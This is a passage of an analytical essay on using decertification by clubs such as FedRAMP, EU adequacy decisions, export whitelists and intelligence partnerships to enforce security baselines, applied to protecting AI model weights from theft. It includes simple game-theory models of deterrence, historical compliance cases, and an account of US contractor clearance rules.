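# Decertification as a Way to Enforce AI Security Standards Among Partners

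## What decertification is and what it protects

In July 2026 FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for US federal agencies, publicly named ten services whose providers had not answered its test messages. FedRAMP (2026) gave the providers until 4 August to submit a plan to fix this. Any that did not respond would lose certification the next day.

Decertification is the withdrawal of a status that gives its holder access to something valuable. It can be a suspension, which is temporary, or a revocation, which lasts until the holder qualifies again. Any group that shares a benefit among its members and can exclude outsiders from it (a club, in the economist's sense) can set a minimum security standard and decertify members who fall below it. The club needs only control of the benefit, not police, courts or legal authority over the member. Governments already use decertification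 to protect secrets, personal data, official computer systems and sensitive technology. It is an open and fairly hard question whether decertification could also protect advanced AI models from theft, because a stolen model differs from most of what these clubs share.

### The five parts

An arrangement of this kind has a benefit, a baseline, a certifier, a trigger and a way back.

A member that is decertified loses the benefit of certification, which for a cloud provider is easier entry to the federal market. The U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies* requires an agency deciding whether to use a cloud service to presume that the security assessment behind a FedRAMP certificate is adequate, so the provider doesn't need a new examination by every department it sells to. An agency can still ask for more if it can show a need. How much the threat of decertification matters to a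 member depends on its outside option, meaning what it can still obtain after losing access. In its certification rules, FedRAMP (2026) warns that even a voluntary cancellation has severe consequences for both the provider and the agencies that use the service, and it asks for 120 days' notice. Revoking a certification causes much the same disruption on the certifier's own side, so a member may reasonably doubt that the certifier will do it.

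The baseline is the minimum security that a member must maintain. It can require documentation or results. FedRAMP currently has both an older type of certification based mainly on documented plans and a newer type based mainly on measured outcomes. The difference matters for enforcement because a member can keep its plans in order while its security practices get worse.

The certifier decides whether the member meets the baseline, usually relying on an assessor, such as an inspector or auditor, to examine the member. FedRAMP (2026) defines FedRAMP as the final assessor of every service, but independent firms typically examine the service first and then again each year. The provider hires these firms, which gives them an obvious reason to please it. FedRAMP can also use a smaller-scale form of decertification on the assessors. It recognises them and can revoke that recognition, and FedRAMP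 (2026) bars it from restoring recognition to a firm that has lost it twice.

The trigger is the event or finding that leads to decertification. Some triggers require evidence that security has failed. For example, the European Commission must act against a country's data-protection status when available information reveals that protection there is no longer adequate. Other triggers require only that the member has failed to show something. The ten cloud services were decertified because their providers had not replied, and nobody had to prove a breach. This kind of trigger is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but an unanswered email is weak evidence about how well a service protects its data.

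The way back is what a member must do to keep or regain its status. Often the certifier accepts a corrective action plan, a commitment to repair the failure by a set date, instead of revoking the member's status immediately. FedRAMP gives a provider that has not set up proper incident reporting three months to do so under such a plan, and may revoke its status afterwards. For unanswered messages, FedRAMP's penalties start with a bad rating in its public marketplace and rise to suspension and then revocation, which the ten services faced. Penalties that start small and rise if the failure continues are called graduated sanctions. Without a way back, a member that has lost its status has nothing more to gain from repairing the fault. If the way back is too easy, a member can let its security lapse and repair it only when caught.

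### How it differs from other penalties

A fine takes a member's money but leaves its access intact. A rich firm can treat the fine as a cost of doing business and carry on, while whatever it secured poorly stays exposed. Decertification at least stops the club from sharing more with a member whose security is weak. Unlike a fine, however, it can take away only what the club provides, so it is a weak deterrent for members that benefit little from the club.

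In a lawsuit, a judge usually orders a remedy after harm has occurred and someone has proved who caused it. A certifier can act earlier and on less evidence, for example when an inspection finds a door unlocked. A member may still sue to keep its status, and in the EU a court can strike down the decision that granted it.

Trade sanctions are more similar to decertification, but they make the target worse off than an ordinary outsider, often over conduct unrelated to the goods in question. Decertification in its plain form only returns a member to the position of an outsider. For example, a country that loses favoured treatment in export licensing can still apply for licences one shipment at a time. In practice, a government can withdraw favoured treatment as a disguised sanction, and other members then learn little from the stated security reason about how to keep their own status.

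Decertifying a member has different stakes from refusing an applicant. An applicant has built nothing on the benefit, whereas a member has arranged its business or defence around it, and the member's partners have arranged theirs around the member. Decertification also cuts off only new intelligence reports or machinery, so the member keeps what it has already received. Most clubs can tolerate this weakness, but it is the central difficulty when the benefit is access to AI models.

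### What model weights are, and why theft is final

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them, over months and at great expense, until the model produces useful outputs. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why these numbers attract thieves more than anything else in an AI company. Reproducing a leading model from scratch takes the training data, the algorithms and an enormous amount of computing. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the structure fixed before training begins), which might be inferred from the weights themselves, and enough computing to run the model. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens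 (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that rate, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

The thief also needs to succeed only once, because a stolen weight file is complete as soon as the transfer ends. An agent inside a foreign ministry has to keep supplying documents as old ones go out of date and the ministry writes new ones. The owner of the weights still has the original, so no missing file reveals the theft. The file's size helps the defender somewhat. RAND notes that leading models take up terabytes of storage, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or block on its way out. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, adds that a company can gather its weights on a few secured servers, while the techniques behind a model are scattered through code, documents,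 conversations and researchers' memories. Weights are therefore probably the AI asset best suited to a security baseline.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once a copy is out. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that hosting sites can take down weights that a developer published on purpose. This stops many casual users, but anyone determined can find a copy that someone else stored or reposted. The developer cannot force a repair onto copies it does not control, and users can strip out the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. The same is true of stolen weights, and a thief also has no reputation or legal standing to protect. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

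RAND counted at least one, and perhaps two, irreversible leaks of models that ranked among the best of their day. Its notes point to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both leaked through someone the developer had chosen to trust, not through a break-in at the developer. Meta had given its weights to approved researchers, and Mistral traced its leak to an employee of an early customer. These cases were small and the models soon became ordinary, but a club should worry about leaks of this kind.

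Although the theft of a leading model is irreversible, the advantage it gives the thief fades. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, and Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best freely downloadable ones. The danger the model poses fades more slowly, if at all, because a model that can help someone build a weapon will still be able to do so after better models exist.

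### Why one member's weakness is everyone's problem

Suppose several members hold the same weights. A thief needs one copy and will look for the easiest. If member *i* has a probability *p*ᵢ of losing its copy in a given year, and the losses are independent of one another, the chance that at least one copy escapes is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

If four careful members of a group each have a 1 per cent risk of a loss and a fifth, careless member has a 20 per cent risk, the chance of at least one loss is about 23 per cent. (These figures are invented for illustration; nobody has good estimates of the real ones.) If all four careful members halve their own risk, the total falls only to about 22 per cent. If the careless member matches the others' standard instead, it falls to about 5 per cent. The careful members therefore have far more to gain from improving the fifth member's security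 than their own, but the fifth bears only part of the damage its carelessness causes. The calculation also assumes that the members' risks are independent, which is generous, since a competent attacker would concentrate on the weak member.

By the same calculation, expelling the careless member cuts the risk to about 4 per cent if it destroys its copy of the model. If it keeps the copy, the risk stays at 23 per cent, and the club loses whatever influence it had over the member responsible for most of that risk. Decertification can withhold the next model, but it protects the current one only if the threat of losing certification leads members to improve their security beforehand, or if the club never handed over the weights. The club can often avoid handing them over, because most uses of a model do not require access to its weights. A member can send requests to a model on someone else's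 secured machines, and the owner can end that access in an afternoon.

Members with separately trained models of similar ability depend less on each other's security than members with identical weights do. If a rival's weights are stolen, a careful company keeps its own product and may even gain customers from the rival's embarrassment. But the thief still gets roughly the capability that the careful company was spending money to protect. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that such a theft could erase years of technological advantage and worsen the race between developers. Both effects reach well beyond the company whose weights were stolen.

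Rivals can also acquire a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a committee of the US Congress that a rival can use distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", to copy much of the teacher's capability without its safeguards. A club could therefore lose ground even if every member's weights were perfectly secure.

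### Four existing clubs

In intelligence sharing, governments pass secret reports to trusted partners. Each government can decide what to share, and stop sharing it, without asking the others.

An adequacy decision is a finding by the European Commission that a country protects personal data well enough for it to flow there from the EU without further safeguards. According to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions*, the Commission proposes the decision and adopts it after an opinion from the European Data Protection Board and approval by representatives of the member countries. The Commission can later suspend or repeal the decision. If it does, Chapter V of the EU's data-protection regulation, *Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations*, requires it to consult the country about remedying the situation that led to the suspension or repeal.

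FedRAMP gives cloud providers their easier path into federal agencies and can revoke it.

Export-control whitelists cover goods and technology with military uses, including the machines that make advanced chips. The exporting government lists the countries or firms that may receive them under lighter licensing, and can remove a name from the list. The United States also lists foreign sites, called validated end-users, which may receive specified goods without a licence for each shipment.

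| Club | Benefit | Baseline | Certifier | Trigger | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence sharing | Partners' secret reports | Agreed rules on vetting, storage and onward disclosure | Each supplying government | A leak, a poor inspection or a loss of trust | Repairs that satisfy the supplier; seldom a fixed procedure |
| EU adequacy decisions | Personal data without further safeguards | Protection essentially equivalent to the EU's | European Commission, subject to the EU's courts | Information that protection has become inadequate, or a court ruling | Consultations, then a new or amended decision |
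| FedRAMP | A presumption that the service's security assessment is adequate | FedRAMP's practices for the service's class | FedRAMP, with help from independent assessors | Failure to follow the rules, including silence | A corrective action plan with a deadline |
| Export-control whitelists | Controlled goods under lighter licensing | Sound export controls in a country, or agreed safeguards at a site | The exporting government | A finding that controls fall short, or a change of policy | Talks or a fresh application, with ordinary licences meanwhile |

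In three of the four cases, the certifier is a government, or a body with a government's powers, that has authority over the members or is at least separate from them. In the fourth, intelligence partners judge one another, and each has its own secrets at risk.

### The question for AI

Among companies, the question is whether rival developers could set a common baseline for protecting model weights and exclude a firm that fell below it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Meserole directs, has six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), all of which have signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities in their most advanced models. A group could withhold that information from a firm with weak security, but the firm would then be easier to steal from because it would no longer hear about new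 attacks. Cloud hosting may offer better leverage where one company runs another's model on its own machines, because the developer shares the weights themselves and can decide where to send future ones.

A government whose companies build leading models might be able to make an ally's access to those models, or to the chips that run them, depend on how well the ally protects the weights on its territory. Governments can also offer both allies and companies classified intelligence about attackers, which Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers lack. In either setting, the club would have to agree on a baseline, perhaps one of the security levels that RAND defines by the kind of attacker each should stop. It would also have to find an assessor who can detect when a member falls short of that baseline before weights are stolen.

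## Theory: when the threat of exclusion works

A member will keep to a club's baseline if complying costs less than the member expects to lose by falling short. The theories of clubs and of repeated games (games the same players play many times) make this condition precise enough to calculate. The calculation explains some cases that look odd in practice, such as a club with a powerful threat that nobody fears.

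### What the members share

Economists call a club's shared benefit, such as a swimming pool or a golf course, a club good if many members can use it at once. James Buchanan introduced the idea in "An Economic Theory of Clubs" (1965). According to *Retrospectives*, an essay on that article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Buchanan wanted each person to be able to pay exactly what he wished for a shared service. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) lists what a club needs to succeed: a resource members can share, a deal that leaves each member better off after paying dues, a fairly cheap way to exclude or penalise outsiders, and a membership nobody wants to leave.

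Members of a security club contribute mostly by taking care, for example when vetting staff and patching servers. This is harder to check than whether a golf club's members have paid their dues. A member can claim to have taken this care when it hasn't, and its partners may not find out for years.

Care also adds up differently from money. Economists traditionally took the amount of a public good to be the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described other possibilities, including a weakest-link rule under which everyone gets only the smallest amount that any one member provides:

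*X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ).

A dyke around a low island works this way if each farmer maintains one stretch, because the sea comes in at the lowest point. A secret that several members hold nearly follows this rule, but even a careful member's copy adds a little risk.

Expelling a member lowers the total when members' contributions add up. Under the weakest-link rule, however, expelling the most careless member helps the club even if it deters nobody, as long as that member no longer holds the secret. A climate agreement can use penalties only to persuade, because a country outside the agreement keeps warming the same atmosphere.

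Members of a weakest-link club also have less reason to free-ride, because a member that does less than the others lowers the level of security that it enjoys itself. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in the laboratory and found that, as the theory predicts, people free-rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, where only the largest contribution counts.

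A member that expects its partners to be careless has little reason to be careful, just as nobody gains from raising one stretch of a dyke above the rest. Low effort by everyone can therefore be as stable as high effort. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* studies members who start out alike but know only their own costs, and finds several equilibria (stable patterns of behaviour), even the best of which is inefficient. A published baseline probably helps here, since it tells members what to expect of one another. But it won't change the behaviour of a member that values the secret less than the care it would have to take, so the club needs a threat for that member.

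### The member's condition

Suppose access to the club is worth *b* a year to a member, which could get *w* a year outside the club (its outside option). Meeting the baseline costs *c* a year. A member that shirks saves *c*, but each year the club permanently excludes it with probability *q*. The member values a gain next year at *d* times the same gain this year, where the discount factor *d* is between 0 and 1. A low *d* can reflect impatience or a fair chance that the whole arrangement will be gone by next year.

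A member that always complies gets *b* − *c* every year. Discounted and added up, that comes to

(*b* − *c*) / (1 − *d*).

Call the value of shirking *V*. The shirker gets *b* this year. Next year it either is still a member, and faces the same prospect again, or is outside and gets *w* for ever:

*V* = *b* + *d*[(1 − *q*)*V* + *q*·*w*/(1 − *d*)].

Solving for *V* gives

*V* = [*b* + *d*·*q*·*w*/(1 − *d*)] / (1 − *d* + *d*·*q*).

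Compliance pays if the complier's total is at least *V*. Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*)(1 − *d* + *d*·*q*) clears the fractions, the terms in *b*(1 − *d*) cancel, and what remains is

*c* ≤ *d*·*q*·(*b* − *w*) / (1 − *d* + *d*·*q*).

A member loses *b* − *w* for each year it is excluded. The rest of the right-hand side is the fraction of that loss that acts as a deterrent. This fraction stays below 1 even when exclusion is certain, because a shirker always keeps its first year's saving.

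The probability *q* is the chance that the certifier detects a failure multiplied by the chance that the club then acts on it. The table assumes *d* = 0.9 and shows the highest compliance cost at which the threat of exclusion still works. The units are arbitrary and the inputs are invented.

| Yearly loss from exclusion (*b* − *w*) | Chance of detection | Chance that the club acts | *q* | Highest *c* |
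|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | always | 0.1 | about 47 |
| 100 | 10% | one time in five | 0.02 | about 15 |
| 30 | 10% | always | 0.1 | about 14 |
| 30 | 10% | one time in five | 0.02 | about 5 |

A club that overlooks four in five detected failures loses about two-thirds of its leverage, even though the benefit it offers is unchanged. At *q* = 0.1, a member that shirks stays in the club for ten years on average before being excluded, and at *q* = 0.02 it stays for fifty. A good outside option weakens the threat of exclusion about as much as a lenient club does, and a member that has both has little reason to fear exclusion.

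Better detection brings diminishing returns. In the first row, doubling detection from 10 to 20 per cent raises the limit from 47 to 64, but certain exclusion raises it only to 90. The clubs that inspect least therefore have the most to gain from inspecting a little more. The limit also depends heavily on patience. If *d* falls to 0.5, the limit in the first row drops from 47 to 9, so a member that sees no long future in the club is very hard to influence with the threat of exclusion.

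*c* is best read as a net cost, because a member that secures its systems also protects itself and would take some precautions even without the club. The threat of exclusion has to induce only the precautions that the member would otherwise skip.

### Whether the club will act

So far the chance that the club acts has been a number plucked from the air. The club has its own calculation to make, and it gains from revoking a member's status only if

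*H* + *E* > *M* + *S*.

*H* is the harm the club avoids by excluding the member, and *E* is the value of the example in deterring everyone else. On the other side, *M* is what the member contributes to the club, and *S* is the cost of switching to a substitute.

Suppose *H* is 40 and *E* is 20. A small member whose contribution *M* and switching cost *S* add up to 30 will lose its status, while a large member for which they add up to 150 will keep it, even if its security is just as bad. Both *M* and *S* tend to grow with a member's size. The harm *H* need not, because a thief who wants a shared secret gains as much by stealing it from a small member as from a large one. Excluding a large member may well impress the others more than excluding a small one, but here *E* would have to rise from 20 to more than 110 for the large member to lose its status.

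The large member can make the same calculation. If it concludes that the club will never exclude it, then *q* is zero and so is the highest *c* that the threat supports, however much the member would lose by exclusion. It would probably lose less anyway, because it produces much of what the club shares and so has a better outside option. Both the chance of exclusion and the loss from it therefore tend to be lowest for large members.

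Nordhaus similarly notes that many sanctions "penalize the penalizer". For example, European sanctions on Russian energy companies are likely to raise energy prices for Europeans. His own proposal for climate policy, a small tariff on imports from countries outside the club, avoids this problem because in his model the country levying the tariff benefits from it. By contrast, a club that decertifies a member loses what that member contributed and gains only safety, which is hard to see.

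*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) recounts how the Soviet Union built a large early-warning radar at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although its treaty with the United States on anti-missile defences allowed such radars only on the edge of the country. American officials pressed the matter for years and tied it to progress on later agreements, but never seriously considered leaving the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. This is some evidence that an indispensable partner can give way to pressure short of exclusion, though slowly. The case is extreme, however, because expelling the other party from a two-party treaty ends the treaty.

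A club is more likely to act on a member's failure if it decides in advance how it will respond. Officials who judge each case afresh will tend to let failures go, because they can see what the member contributes but can only guess how much making an example of it would deter others. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, describe how trade negotiators dealt with this problem. Under the old world trade agreement, the GATT, either party to a dispute could veto a panel's findings or the retaliation that followed, and members authorised sanctions only once in its history. Under the World Trade Organization, which replaced it, members adopt a panel's report unless they unanimously reject it, and panels work to deadlines.

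Governments do not always want such a firm rule. Downs and colleagues argue that political leaders deliberately keep trade penalties low because each expects to want to break the rules someday, when a domestic industry demands protection. Members of a security club who set their own penalties would also be tempted to keep them low.

### Punishing the wrong member

A break-in is ambiguous evidence. The victim may have been careless, or it may have done everything right and met a very good attacker.

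*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses a similar problem in a cartel whose firms cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, and a low price can mean either that someone has secretly produced too much or that demand fell. If the firms ignored low prices, cheating would be profitable. So they respond to a low price by abandoning the cartel for a while, which means that weak demand can start a price war even though nobody has cheated. Similarly, a club with imperfect monitoring cannot deter cheating without sometimes punishing members who have complied.

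The member's condition can take this into account. If the club also excludes a member that complies, with probability *f* each year, the same algebra gives

*c* ≤ *d*·(*q* − *f*)·(*b* − *w*) / (1 − *d* + *d*·*q*).

Deterrence depends on how much more likely the club is to exclude a careless member than a careful one. In the first row of the table, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent a year halves the limit, from 47 to about 24. If the club excludes careful and careless members equally often, the limit is zero, however harsh the penalty or valuable the access, because taking care no longer changes what happens to the member.

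This bears on which failures a club should punish. The economist David Pearce concluded in 1992 that cartels generally do worse when they punish mildly but in response to a wider range of signals, because a wider range separates good behaviour from bad less well. The blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes the passage.

In an invented example, half of careless members and a quarter of careful ones file their security paperwork late, while 10 per cent of careless members and 1 per cent of careful ones fail a staged break-in. Carelessness saves a member 10 a year. To cancel that saving, a penalty for late paperwork has to be 40, since 40 times the 25-point gap is 10. Careful members would then lose an average of 10 a year. A penalty for failing the staged break-in has to be about 111, but careful members would lose an average of only about 1 a year. On this reasoning, a club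 should keep its heaviest penalty for the evidence that best distinguishes careless members from careful ones who were unlucky.

### Starting with small penalties

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation. She found that the arrangements that lasted had several features in common, including graduated sanctions, which start small.

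The two views conflict less than they seem to. Pearce's argument is about a cartel whose firms reliably carry out any punishment they have agreed on, but real clubs often balk at heavy punishments. A penalty one-fifth as painful as exclusion, applied every time, deters as well as exclusion applied one time in five. The club also loses less with the smaller penalty because the member soon resumes contributing, and the penalty does far less damage when the finding is wrong.

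Clubs can find small benefits to withhold. Chayes and Chayes describe how Japan came under pressure in 1989 to join a ban on ivory trade. Japan had offered to host the next conference of the wildlife-trade treaty in Kyoto, and other governments freely suggested that they would reject the offer if Japan opted out of the ban. Japan joined, but the United States had also hinted at trade sanctions, so the decision can't be attributed to the conference alone.

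The first step on the ladder must hurt, however. Suppose that a member's first detected failure brings only a warning, and a second brings exclusion. The member then does best to shirk until the warning arrives and comply from then on. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, that gives it ten years of neglect on average. To prevent this, the loss *L* from the first penalty has to satisfy

*c* ≤ *d* × (chance of detection) × *L*,

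so that with *d* = 0.9 and 10 per cent detection, *L* must be at least eleven times the yearly saving. If *b* − *w* is 100 and compliance costs 10, a suspension of about fifteen months is enough. If compliance costs 40, the suspension has to last almost thirteen years, which in most fields is as good as permanent. Graduated sanctions therefore suit modest baselines, or failures that the certifier can detect quickly. Where a single lapse can do irreversible harm, a free first warning is a poor bargain.

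### How much a club can ask

A model of trade treaties by Downs and colleagues shows the same relation between demands and penalties. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a set number of periods. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent. The deepest cut that any threat can sustain is about 37 per cent, and it requires a threat to abandon the treaty for ever, which game theorists call the grim strategy. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because they increase the gain from cheating faster than the gain from the treaty.

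Nordhaus modelled a climate club whose members adopt a minimum price on carbon emissions and levy a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions, each of which joins only if joining makes it richer, and tried 44 combinations of four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10 per cent. He then searched for stable coalitions, in which no group of regions could gain by joining or leaving the club.

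With no tariff, no region joined. If all the other high-income countries were in the club and the carbon price were $25 a ton, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if there were no tariff, but gain $44.1 billion if the tariff were 4 per cent. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2 per cent or more was enough to bring in all or nearly all of the regions. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5 per cent to achieve most of the possible gains. At $100, it never attracted every region, even with a 10 per cent tariff. With mid-range tariffs, a required price of $100 produced a lower average global carbon price than a required price of $50.

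Nordhaus's explanation applies to any club. A higher target requires members to spend more but leaves the penalty for staying out unchanged. Past some point, countries lose less by accepting the penalty than by meeting the target. As members leave, fewer countries levy the tariff, so the penalty shrinks. In the terms used above, a higher baseline raises *c*, and each departure lowers *b* − *w* for those who remain. A security club that sets its baseline too high could therefore end up with less security than one with a lower baseline.

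Nordhaus simulated clubs under more favorable conditions than they would face in practice. He assumed that outsiders do not retaliate and that governments carry out the treaties they negotiate, so no member joins and then secretly cheats. In a security club, secret cheating by members causes most of the trouble. His results also changed considerably when he varied the cost of cutting emissions, especially at higher carbon prices. The simulation is therefore better evidence that a threshold exists than of where it is.

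### Unwilling or unable

This reasoning assumes that a member can comply and is deciding whether to. Chayes and Chayes, a law professor and a former US Air Force under-secretary, argue that governments rarely break treaties on purpose. In their view, governments more often fail to comply because the text is ambiguous, they lack the money or skill to do what they promised, or the change takes time. They regard sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use.

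Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of the member states had fully reported how much of these chemicals they consumed. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. Wealth does not guarantee capacity either. Inspectors in Iraq found that its nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, even though both countries presumably had the will and the means to control such exports.

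If a member cannot comply, *c* exceeds any limit the formula can produce. The club can still exclude the member, which has some value in a weakest-link club, but only help will bring the member up to the baseline.

Downs and colleagues accept that governments mostly comply with their treaties and that formal enforcement is rare, but they deny that this makes enforcement unnecessary. They compare that inference to the reasoning of a school board member who finds that orchestras with few rehearsals make no more mistakes than orchestras with many, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and without enforcement they sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. For example, SALT II, a US–Soviet agreement to limit nuclear arms, allowed the number of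 weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

When a treaty did require a lot, leading naval powers that knew what their ships weighed cheated deliberately. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited converted aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, but two American ones were closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent.

Both arguments draw on the same case, oil tankers that flushed their tanks at sea. From 1954 an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge, but until 1978 discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Governments then switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes stress that port officials could easily check for the tanks, whereas nobody could monitor discharges in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues stress that a port could turn away or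 detain a tanker without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator some $20,000, far more than the typical fine.

The tankers are the closest example to decertification in this dispute, but they can't settle the dispute because detection and punishment improved together. The formula suggests why both were needed. Since *q* is a product, raising one factor achieves little while the other is close to zero.

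For a security club, the dispute matters most when a member has just failed an inspection. The certifier often can't tell whether the member was unable or unwilling to comply, and a corrective action plan that includes help is one way to find out. A member that lacked the skill will probably use the help and meet the deadline. One that was saving money has a strong incentive to miss it, and the club then needs the threat of exclusion. The argument of Downs and colleagues also implies that a club cannot judge its threat by its compliance rate alone, because compliance will be high if the baseline requires nothing new.

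### Four predictions

The number of revocations is also a poor test, because a club could have none either when the threat works perfectly or when nobody believes it. These situations differ in how members behave after a certifier finds a fault and in how long faults last before anyone finds them. The two conditions lead to four predictions that evidence from real clubs could support or contradict.

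**The threat of exclusion weakens when detection is poor.** Members will let their security slide even if they value access highly. Serious faults will be old by the time they are found, and breaches, leaks or outsiders will reveal them more often than the club's own inspections. It would count against this prediction if members of a club that hardly inspects kept up burdensome precautions they would not have taken for their own sake.

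**The threat of exclusion weakens when a member has a good outside option.** Among members of the same club under the same rules, those with an alternative should fix fewer of their security problems and take longer to do it. A member should also become harder to influence when a substitute for the club appears.

**The threat of exclusion is weaker against a member the club depends on.** Large contributors can be expected to receive warnings, extensions and special arrangements for failures that would lose small members their status. A single case of a club revoking a major member's access over a security failure, despite real harm to the club, would be strong evidence against this prediction.

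**The threat of exclusion does less to improve security when members are excluded for reasons that have little to do with it.** If a certifier withdraws status over a trade quarrel, or over a lapse that careful and careless members commit equally often, *q* and *f* are close together and the remaining members gain little by taking more care. They will instead work on whatever does affect their status, such as prompt paperwork or good relations with the government concerned.

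## Case histories: intelligence partners audited, warned or cut off

Before a government shares secrets with an ally or company, it checks the people who will read them and their organisation, building and computers. Partners that fail these checks can lose access, so intelligence sharing could show whether the threat of exclusion makes them careful. In most of the best-known cut-offs, however, the supplier was angry about something other than the partner's security. Austria's case is the closest to a cut-off over poor security, although it began with a police raid rather than an inspection.

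### How a partner gets access

A personnel clearance is a government's judgement, after a background check, that it can trust someone with secrets up to a certain level. It does not entitle the holder to read any particular file. eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which contains the US federal rules for contractors, requires an authorised person to hold a clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need the information for their work.

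A company needs its own clearance. According to eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, it cannot apply for one itself, so a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it. The company's senior manager, security officer and insider threat official must all hold clearances, and any foreign owner's influence must stay within limits the government accepts.

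This facility clearance lets employees see secrets but not store them on site. The *32 CFR Part 2004 National Industrial Security Directive* (2018), from ISOO, the office that oversees the programme, requires a separate finding that the company can store them safely. Officials approve vaults built to a federal standard, and "closed areas" for material too big or awkward for a safe. They also accredit, or approve, each computer system to handle information up to a stated level of secrecy.

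Governments apply these checks to one another through security agreements. Each side typically promises to protect the other's secrets about as well as its own, show them only to cleared people who need them, report any loss, and accept visits from the other's security officials.

Most such agreements also include originator control, the rule that whoever produced a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it. A German service that receives a British report may not pass it to France, or to a German court, without Britain's permission. Britain has to trust the German service to keep that promise, because the service already has the document. The US government applies the same idea internally. ISOO lists three agencies that control the release of particular kinds of secret, such as the Department of Energy for nuclear weapons data. A foreign-owned contractor with a facility clearance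 may still have to wait for one of these agencies to agree before it can see such secrets.

### How the United States suspends a company

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees most cleared American contractors. When its inspectors find a weakness, they normally set a timetable for fixing it. If that fails, or the problem is serious enough, the agency can suspend, or "invalidate", the company's clearance. Under the eCFR rule, a company with an invalidated clearance may not bid for or receive new classified contracts, but may continue existing ones if the agency that awarded them agrees.

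The Defense Security Service (DSS), which later became part of DCSA, issued an invalidation notice about a company that had no senior manager cleared to the required level and no acceptable plan for getting one. DSS told the customer agency that the invalidation would last until DSS had confirmed that the problems had been fixed. It also asked the agency whether the company could continue its current work, which was the agency's decision.

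This arrangement separates two judgements that a club usually has to make together. The security agency decides whether the company is safe, and the customer weighs what the government would lose by stopping the work. A customer waiting for a radar has a strong reason to let the work continue, so invalidation mainly threatens a company's future income. It probably worries a firm about to bid for a large contract much more than one with ten years of orders.

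Revocation is the final step. DCSA may revoke a company's clearance if the company can't or won't protect classified information, or can't comply with the security rules. The company must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. The rule also provides for administrative termination, which closes the clearance of a company that no longer needs one. ISOO's directive uses stricter wording. Under it, the responsible agency "revokes" the eligibility of a company that can't or won't protect classified information, where the contractor rule says "may". The directive also directs that agency to coordinate interim measures with the customers first.

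The larger weakness is detection, because inspections are less frequent than Pentagon guidance generally requires. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, found that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency completed 4,634 security reviews in the 2025 fiscal year. At that rate, each of the more than 12,500 cleared facilities would be reviewed roughly once every two and a half to three years, while the guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months. In 2023 the agency told its superiors that it had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30 per cent of cleared industry. It asked for more inspectors, but by September 2025 the Pentagon had adopted none of its proposals.

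DCSA officials told GAO that they found 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year they put off a review. This is not a controlled comparison, because the agency chooses which reviews to delay, but it is what one would expect if companies relax their security between reviews. The agency also relies heavily on contractors to report their own violations. Contractors reported most of the 815 security violations it recorded in 2025, typically after classified information had "spilled" onto an ordinary computer. If a certifier readily revoked clearances over reported spills, contractors would soon report fewer of them.

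### The raid in Vienna

Until 2021 Austria's domestic intelligence service was the BVT, which also had police powers. It belonged to the Club de Berne, an informal forum where the domestic services of the EU countries, Norway and Switzerland exchange information.

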